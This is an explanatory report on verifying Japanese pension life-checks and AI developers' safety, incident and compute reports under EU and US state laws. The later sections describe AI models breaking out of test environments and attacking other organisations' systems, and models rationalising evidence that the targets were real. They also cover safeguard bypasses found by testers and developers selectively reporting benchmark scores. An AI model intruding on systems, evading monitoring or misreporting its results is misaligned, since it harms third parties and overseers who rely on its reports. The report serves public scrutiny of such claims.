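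The service wrote to them in February 2014. It later set aside 599 people who lived abroad and 479 who had died since their last yearly declaration and whose deaths had been reported. It checked the remaining 7,207 in up to three steps. First, it read the replies. Then it compared the details with resident records, either through the national network or by asking town halls for copies. Finally, its staff visited or made similar inquiries about everyone whose case was still unresolved after the records check.

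| Step | People covered | Alive | Dead | Missing | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the form | 7,207 | 6,613 | 4 | 12 | 578 |
| Resident records | 6,643 | 4,599 | 26 | – | 2,018 |
| Visits and similar inquiries | 2,582 | 2,286 | 207 | 89 | 0 |

The second and third steps together found 233 people dead and 89 missing, and the service stopped all 322 pensions. These people made up 4.5% of those checked, about 17 times the share in the random sample after excluding its false alarms. The two groups differed in age and the checks were four years apart, but most of the difference probably came from the premium filter. In Saitama, next to Tokyo, 24 of 159 pensioners had died, but in seven other prefectures the service found nobody dead or missing.

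Visits found 89% of the 233 deaths and records found 11%. The records were still useful, because they settled 4,625 cases and so cut the number of people to visit by almost two-thirds. They may also have pointed to more deaths than the 26 they confirmed. If a town hall had deleted someone's record years earlier, the service might have found no match, which would have put that person among the 2,018 who needed a visit. Even so, 89% of the people in the last step were alive.

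The total of 233 is a minimum, because nobody visited the 4,599 people whom resident records listed as alive, as they had Kato. A household like his would probably never have been on the list, because the town hall keeps collecting nursing care premiums from a pensioner it believes is alive, and the ministry had left out anyone whose premiums were deducted from their pension. The third check was well designed to catch families who had reported a death to the town hall but hidden it from the pension service, but not those who had hidden it from both.

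### Under 2%, or about 68%?

The simplest way to score the declarations is to divide the number of deaths families admitted by the number the check found, which gives 4 out of 233, or 1.7%. By this measure, asking families whether a pensioner was alive was close to useless.

But the 233 leaves out the 479 deaths that the service had set aside. There was a sensible administrative reason for that. These pensioners had died between one yearly declaration and the next, the pension service had been told, and there was nothing to correct. For measuring how often families tell the truth, though, they are the most important people in the exercise. With them included, 712 of the people on the original list had died and families had reported 483 of the deaths:

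(4 + 479) / (233 + 479) = 483 / 712 = 67.8%

If all 89 missing people were dead as well, the figure would be about 60%.

So the detection rate rises from under 2% to about 68%, even though families did nothing differently. The lower figure shows how many of the overlooked deaths another letter would reveal, which matters to someone deciding whether to send letters or visitors. It is almost useless for judging how honest families are, because the ministry had already removed nearly all the families who reported a death. The higher figure is a better guide to how many deaths the service would learn of if it relied on families alone.

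The 1.7% does not show that relatives lied about the other 229 deaths, because the ministry's tables do not match the replies to the outcomes. The service got no reply from 434 people, and another 144 letters never arrived. All 229 of the dead could be among those 578, in which case nobody answered the letter falsely, or every one of them could have had a relative who wrote that they were well. The difference matters because a family that did not reply could lose the pension, whereas a false reply might have kept it going. But these people had been drawing pensions that depended on a yearly declaration, so in many cases somebody had probably sent in a false one before.

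The 68% comes from a list that the ministry chose because it looked suspicious, and families did better in other checks. In the random sample, the service had already stopped paying 47 of the 48 people who had died, or 98%. Among pensioners who had not used their medical insurance, ordinary notices covered at least 2,058 deaths, or about 88%, and the check uncovered another 270. Families appeared less reliable when officials aimed a check more narrowly at doubtful cases.

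A score for AI developers would have the same problem. Someone who collected only false figures exposed by outsiders would find that the developers had admitted very few of them, however many accurate figures they had published. Like the Japanese totals, the collection would also leave out cases that nobody had found.

### A duty to report, and a document to prove it

In August 2012, parliament passed a law that dealt with missing pensioners rather than dead ones. According to an assessment of the proposal by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the pension service could already suspend a pension when it learned that nobody knew where the pensioner was, but it usually learned this only if the family chose to report it. Since April 2014, anyone in a pensioner's household has had to tell the service if the pensioner has been missing for more than a month.

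The ministry had considered making all 38 million pensioners send in a yearly declaration again. It estimated that postage would cost pensioners 1.9 billion yen and the government 3 billion yen a year, and decided that the new legal duty on households would bring the same benefit for much less. This assumed that households would comply.

The service received only 288 reports from households in fiscal 2016. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications compared this with police figures for 2016. Police took missing-person reports that year for 19,707 people aged 70 or over. Among the missing people of all ages whom they located that year, 19% had been missing for at least a month. Applying that share to the older group gives about 3,700 people, so households seem to have reported about 8% of the cases they should have.

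The estimate is rough. Older people may be found sooner than younger ones, and someone who lived alone had nobody at home to report them. But a family that wanted to hide a disappearance would not have gone to the police, so the police figures miss the worst cases. Even if the true number were a quarter of the estimate, more than two-thirds of cases would have gone unreported.

Most of these families were not hiding anything, since somebody had already told the police. Auditors from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that neither the health ministry nor the pension service's head office had asked the police or town halls to tell families about the new reporting duty. The service later questioned people who had filed their report three months or more after the pensioner disappeared. Just over 60% said they had not known about the duty, according to the internal affairs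 ministry's *「年金業務の運営に関する行政評価・監視」の結果に基づく勧告に対する改善措置状況（2回目のフォローアップ）の概要* (2021). They had an obvious reason to claim this, but the police figures make their answer believable.

Many of the reports that did arrive were late. Of the 54 reports the auditors examined from 45 pension offices, 19 had come more than a year after the first month of absence, and 15 of those had come more than three years after. Some of this delay dated from before 2014, when there was no duty to report. Payments continued in the meantime, and in one case totaled about 13 million yen.

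Families could usually keep this money. The pension offices told the auditors that a right to a pension lasts until death, so they could not reclaim payments without knowing when the pensioner had died. They therefore saw little point in asking where the money had gone. In another case, the service paid about 11 million yen after a 79-year-old disappeared in September 2009. A legal declaration later set the date of death at seven years after the disappearance, and the service asked for the return of only the 477,238 yen it had paid since that date. A household that reported promptly would have lost the pension years earlier.

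The second reform brought back something like the certificate that the government had dropped in 1998. Since February 2017, a status declaration must include a copy of the resident record or the pensioner's individual number, which Japan gives every resident. The service accepts a few substitutes, such as a hospital's certificate of admission, and exempts people registered as living abroad. Once the service has the number, it can match the pensioner's records every month, and the pensioner no longer has to send in the form. If neither the record nor the number arrives after a reminder, and no nursing care premiums are being deducted from the pension, staff are supposed to visit. If they still can't confirm that the person is alive, the service can suspend the pension.

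This should stop frauds like the one of 2013, because a family can't easily produce a current resident record for someone whose death the town hall has registered. It doesn't help when the death was never registered. The pension roll has also come to depend more heavily on the resident register. According to a Japan Pension Service leaflet, since July 2011 the service has learned of deaths from resident records and in principle no longer asks the family for a separate notice. This reduces paperwork for bereaved families, but it also means that a family concealing a death has one fewer false statement to make.

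To find a death like Kato's, the service still needs evidence from outside the register, such as medical insurance records. It ran no nationwide checks between the one ordered in fiscal 2013 and the 2018 audit. In 2019 the health ministry told the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that nationwide checks would start taking place about every three years, using data on people who had not claimed medical care and on returned letters. It also hoped to pass the results to town halls so they could correct their own registers. The service picked out the first group of pensioners in July 2020, but had to plan around COVID-19 and was still arranging the home visits in May 2021.

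## What must AI developers report about safety and compute, and who checks it?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers report on the risks of their models. Of the four, only Illinois requires an outside audit, and the first is not due until 2028. Until then, a developer could be fined for reporting a false figure, but only if someone noticed that it was false. The EU's regulator is best placed to notice, because it can demand a company's records and test its models.

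### Four kinds of figure

A system card consists mostly of safety evaluation results, which cover both dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, such as lying to a user about what the model has done. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the developer's protections on the model. Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong and mostly go to a government office rather than the public. Training compute is a single number that many developers keep private, although it determines which laws apply to a model.

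OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 is old for this field, but it is a useful example because several testers contributed to it. OpenAI itself looked for deception in a large set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, and found it in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoned answers, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Nobody outside the company could repeat that test, because it depended on OpenAI's own conversations and on the model's private reasoning, which customers do not see.

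METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes. METR used its own tasks and timings of human workers. Another team could attempt something similar with a paid account and the tasks that METR has made public, though it would lack the background information that OpenAI gave METR.

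The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to break the model's safeguards. It found several ways around the model's built-in refusals and one that beat every layer of protection, which OpenAI then began fixing. Anyone who repeated the attack after the fix would be testing a different system from the one the institute tested. The card does not give the model's training compute.

### The European Union

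The EU AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, but it puts its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

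The provider bases the notice on its own count of training compute. If the provider sends no notice, the Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed. The provider must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Providers of these models have to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act says little about how to test, but a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter normally sends the AI Office a Model Report before it releases a model, with the test results and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. It also has to bring in independent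 evaluators, unless the model is much like one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. Under the Code, the deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

According to the European Commission, most relevant providers have signed the Code. Outside evaluation is therefore close to a requirement for them, but a company that doesn't sign can try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

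The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model for its own tests, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Article 101 of the Act allows a fine of this size if a provider deliberately or carelessly gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

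The AI Office starts with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. A conversation between engineers can probably find an honest mistake quite well, but it is less likely to expose a lie, as Arakawa's officials found with the relatives of the missing woman of 110. The AI Office would have to ask for logs or run its own tests to expose one, and it may not have the staff to do so often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

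The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It delayed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. High-risk systems are a separate category from models with systemic risk, and the Commission's powers over the models began on schedule. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office receives serious incident reports from those providers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

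### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

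A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

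Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

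The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. The only reportable incident that involves no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test of such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public does not see the incident reports or the summaries about internal use, because both are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will give the governor and legislature an anonymised yearly report on incidents.

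SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban without facing this fine.

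California's million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. Under the EU rules, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. Bad publicity might worry a developer more than the Californian fine, but it too depends on somebody discovering the violation.

An employee is the person most likely to expose a false report. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to think the company has broken the act, and it lets them report directly to the attorney general. It might not cover an engineer who knew only that a training run had used more compute than the company admitted. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation.

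California's SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not give it the power to test a model or inspect a training log. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, somewhat overstates the government's powers when it describes the act as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The report does accept that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The law firm Akerman found that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

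Steptoe notes that earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, but that SB 53 does not. California took a partial step back towards such audits on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and that AB 1405 orders a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from carrying out the audits it covers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also describes the laws as a framework for organisations that can assess AI systems. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor.

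### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of California's wording, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the $500 million revenue test, the contents of the transparency report, and the ban on false statements with its good-faith exception. Developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

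The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final text kept several provisions of the version New York's legislators first passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Like SB 53, the law does not require an outside audit. The regulator may add its own reporting duties, so New York could in principle require more than California does.

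Some descriptions of the New York law are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York law as covering only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and setting the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people. The amended text has no cost condition and sets the threshold at 50 people, as in California.

Illinois passed the first state law to require an outside audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and its thresholds match California's. According to Levi and colleagues, from January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The penalty for failing to have the audit done is up to $1 million the first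 time and up to $3 million after that.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, gives the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must describe the methods, assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departure from the law.

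This is an audit of compliance, so an auditor could find that a developer had kept every promise in its framework and never assess whether the model was dangerous. The same part of the bill also bans false statements, so the auditor would seem to have to check whether the published test results were accurate. But nothing in it tells the auditor to rerun any tests. If a developer tested a model half-heartedly and accurately reported the low score, it is hard to see which requirement the auditor would say it had broken.

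### Federal rules

The federal government collected figures like these for a short time. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to require these reports every quarter, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

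In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The administration finalised a voluntary framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Government testers may learn a good deal from a month with an unreleased model, but outsiders cannot judge how much while the rules for the tests are secret. Developers are also free to refuse the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith".

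Congress could still replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. California's SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so a weak federal act could leave the public with less information than California requires now.

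### The compute threshold

California, New York and Illinois's engrossed bill all use training compute to decide which models are covered, but none of them requires transparency reports to include the figure, though a report under California's SB 53 must list the languages a model supports. The developer calculates the compute itself, and if the total is 10²⁶ or less, it does not have to produce a transparency report for that model, however capable the model is.

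Suppose a training run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but the developer puts it at 0.9 × 10²⁶. That is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to report it and has sent no one a false figure. Illinois would not require an auditor either, unless another of the company's models had already passed the threshold. The Japan Pension Service's third check could miss households like Sogen Kato's in a similar way.

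The attorney general might argue that a developer who kept quiet in this way had failed to publish a required document, which carries the same maximum penalty of $1 million as a false statement. The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and how it is managed, so it may not cover a claim about compute alone. The EU is better placed here because it asks for notice at a lower threshold, can demand the underlying documentation, and can fine a provider for a misleading answer.

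California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Outsiders could check fairly easily whether a company meets a revenue threshold, at least if it is listed and has audited accounts, but they might not be able to check a threshold based on compute.

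### Who checks each figure

These were the arrangements in December 2026, with later start dates where they apply.

| Figure | Who reports it | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability and misalignment tests | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The public, in summary; the EU AI Office, in a fuller report from companies that signed the Code | Evaluators the developer lets in; the AI Office, which can test the model; Illinois auditors from 2028, for compliance |
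| Safeguard tests | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators or a government institute | Mostly the public, through system cards; the EU AI Office | The AI Office; outside testers, if the safeguards have not changed since |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's financial services department from 2027 | Mainly the developer's own staff; Illinois auditors from 2028, for compliance |
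| Serious incidents | The developer; in the three states, members of the public too | The EU AI Office; California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's financial services department from 2027 | The offices that receive the reports; staff who go to the authorities |
| Training compute | The developer | The European Commission, above 10²⁵ FLOP; no routine recipient in the three states | The EU AI Office, which can demand the documentation |

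## Have AI developers' published figures turned out to be wrong?

AI developers' published figures have turned out to be wrong several times since 2024, though no developer in the cases below is known to have made up a number. Usually, the developer tested one version of a model and released another, or someone later checked things the developer had not. The clearest examples are capability scores, which measure how good a model is at something like mathematics or conversation, because outsiders can often run those tests themselves. Safety figures are harder to check, and most of the known corrections to them came from the companies that published them.

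### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to look closely at AI benchmark scores in general.

OpenAI's claim about o3's FrontierMath score was not necessarily false. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched what Epoch found. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it do things like run code) or more test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while answering). The two also used different sets of problems, with OpenAI testing o3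 on 180 from a November 2024 version of FrontierMath and Epoch using 290 from a February 2025 version.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, the version released in April was also a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 stayed in the larger set and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. So unless Epoch replaced or corrected many of the original problems, something else must have lowered the score. The most likely causes are the new model version and less test-time compute, but Epoch's result doesn't show how much each contributed.

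There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, there was no public mention of the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3.

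This made people wonder whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI had promised not to, but The Decoder reports that the agreement was only verbal, and the set of 50 problems that could have checked this was not ready. The April result is mild evidence against the suspicion, since a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored well in Epoch's test too. In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still carried a note that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

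Epoch depended on OpenAI for funding but still published a score less than half of OpenAI's headline figure. It could do this because the model was commercially available and Epoch was free to publish its own tests.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to score each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. That score put Maverick second, according to the news report *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

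The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta disclosed this in the fine print, where outside researchers found it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The drop in rank may exaggerate the difference, because many models on the site have similar scores.

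Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported in January 2026. LeCun was starting his own company and had other complaints about Meta, but this complaint is consistent with the fine print.

A few weeks after the release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. LMArena did not require companies to publish the scores of private variants. A company could therefore test many and publish only the best, which inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score β̂ is partly luck, because it depends on which people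 happened to vote. For N variants of similar quality,

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

so on average the highest score is better than a single honest attempt would get.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

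Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

If a margin of 20 points is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good models should score about two standard errors above their average. Luck alone would therefore have given Meta roughly 20 points. Gains of 50 or 100 points require variants that voters really do prefer. LMArena sees nothing wrong with finding such a variant, since the company then learns which of its models is best. But this defence is valid only if the company releases that variant,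 and with Llama 4 Meta released a different one.

Willison was also disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address the practice of picking the best score. Both sides had an interest in the argument, since LMArena was defending its own product and several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta's that had complained that LMArena rarely showed Cohere's model to voters. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so it is not known how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

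### Three incidents, then four

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported on 30 July that in three incidents its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The tests should have been sealed off from the internet, but someone had set them up wrongly.

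In September the reported number of incidents rose to four. Anthropic explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which were found in August while staff were assembling records for METR. The missed incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

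Even this small number depends on whether one counts incidents or test runs. One of the July incidents consisted of four runs that all attacked the same target, so Anthropic could have reported six runs in July and seven in September.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were explaining away good evidence that they were not. When researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its attack and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

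An outside test supports the later explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake cannot have been the whole problem.

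These incidents also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's system cards. The cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but the company's pre-release tests had not shown that it could be this severe. No test had included both a task with no legitimate solution and mixed signals about whether the systems were real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The published results may all have been accurate, but they came from tests that left out the situation in which the model behaved worst.

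### A risk rating that was too low

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, in which it rates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026, it rated the risk from its models "very low", but in the August edition it judged that the risk had been "low" at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains why.

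From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the model. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous conversation without going back to the raw transcripts.

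Anthropic eventually used another Claude model to search those transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of them, and people deliberately testing the safeguards had produced all but 62 of the rest. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did little harm, but the February rating was still wrong, because Anthropic had not thought to include these platforms. Comparing the report with the filter logs would not have revealed the error. In Japan, comparing the pension roll with the resident register failed in the same way when a family had not reported a death.

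Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low". The new rating applies to the present and does not correct the February rating. The company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

A changed threshold also makes the two reports harder to compare. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, so "below the threshold" no longer means what it did. Because Anthropic disclosed the change, this is not a false figure.

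Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 check the draft report against internal messages and documents. The review called the draft largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Such a leak can make a test result misleading, because the model may have already seen the questions. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published the report anyway, saying that some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

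### What OpenAI did not announce

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI had known about this and chosen not to disclose it, according to the Reuters story that KSL carried as *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said it was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

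It isn't clear that OpenAI ever published a total that these incidents proved wrong. But anyone who judged its safety record in August by counting the incidents it had announced would have counted too few.

The Hugging Face break-in is a less certain example. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated it and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved, but does not attribute that belief to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened before and after.

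### Outside reviews of safety claims

Few outsiders have been able to compare a developer's safety conclusion with the evidence behind it. METR did so for the part of Anthropic's August report on AI speeding up AI research, using a private version of the report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

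Readers are unlikely to be able to tell who was right about the threshold. The review was part of a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

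Some reviews cannot test the numbers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find a weak argument or a contradiction, but would probably have missed an incorrect test result that fitted the rest of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it asked for no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

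Government testers have also found problems where there was no developer's figure for comparison. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that all four initially refused to help with violence and attacks on infrastructure, but that in under 12 hours on each, the investigators obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. This is worrying, but it contradicts a published score only if a developer had claimed a particular success rate against the same kind of persistent questioning.

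### Four kinds of wrong figure

A figure can be wrong because the developer invented it, knowing that no real result supports it. The developer may instead have reported selectively, leaving out a less flattering result or an important fact. The figure may be out of date, like most entries for centenarians in Japan's family registers. Or it may have been measured differently, so that someone who uses another method or looks in more places gets another answer.

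| Claim | What the developer published | What emerged later | Who found it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% for the released model | Epoch AI | Measured differently |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | Second place | 32nd place for the released model | Outside researchers | Selectively reported |
| Break-ins during Claude's tests | Three incidents | Four incidents | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | Measured differently |
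| Biological weapons risk in February 2026 | Very low | Low | Anthropic | Measured differently |
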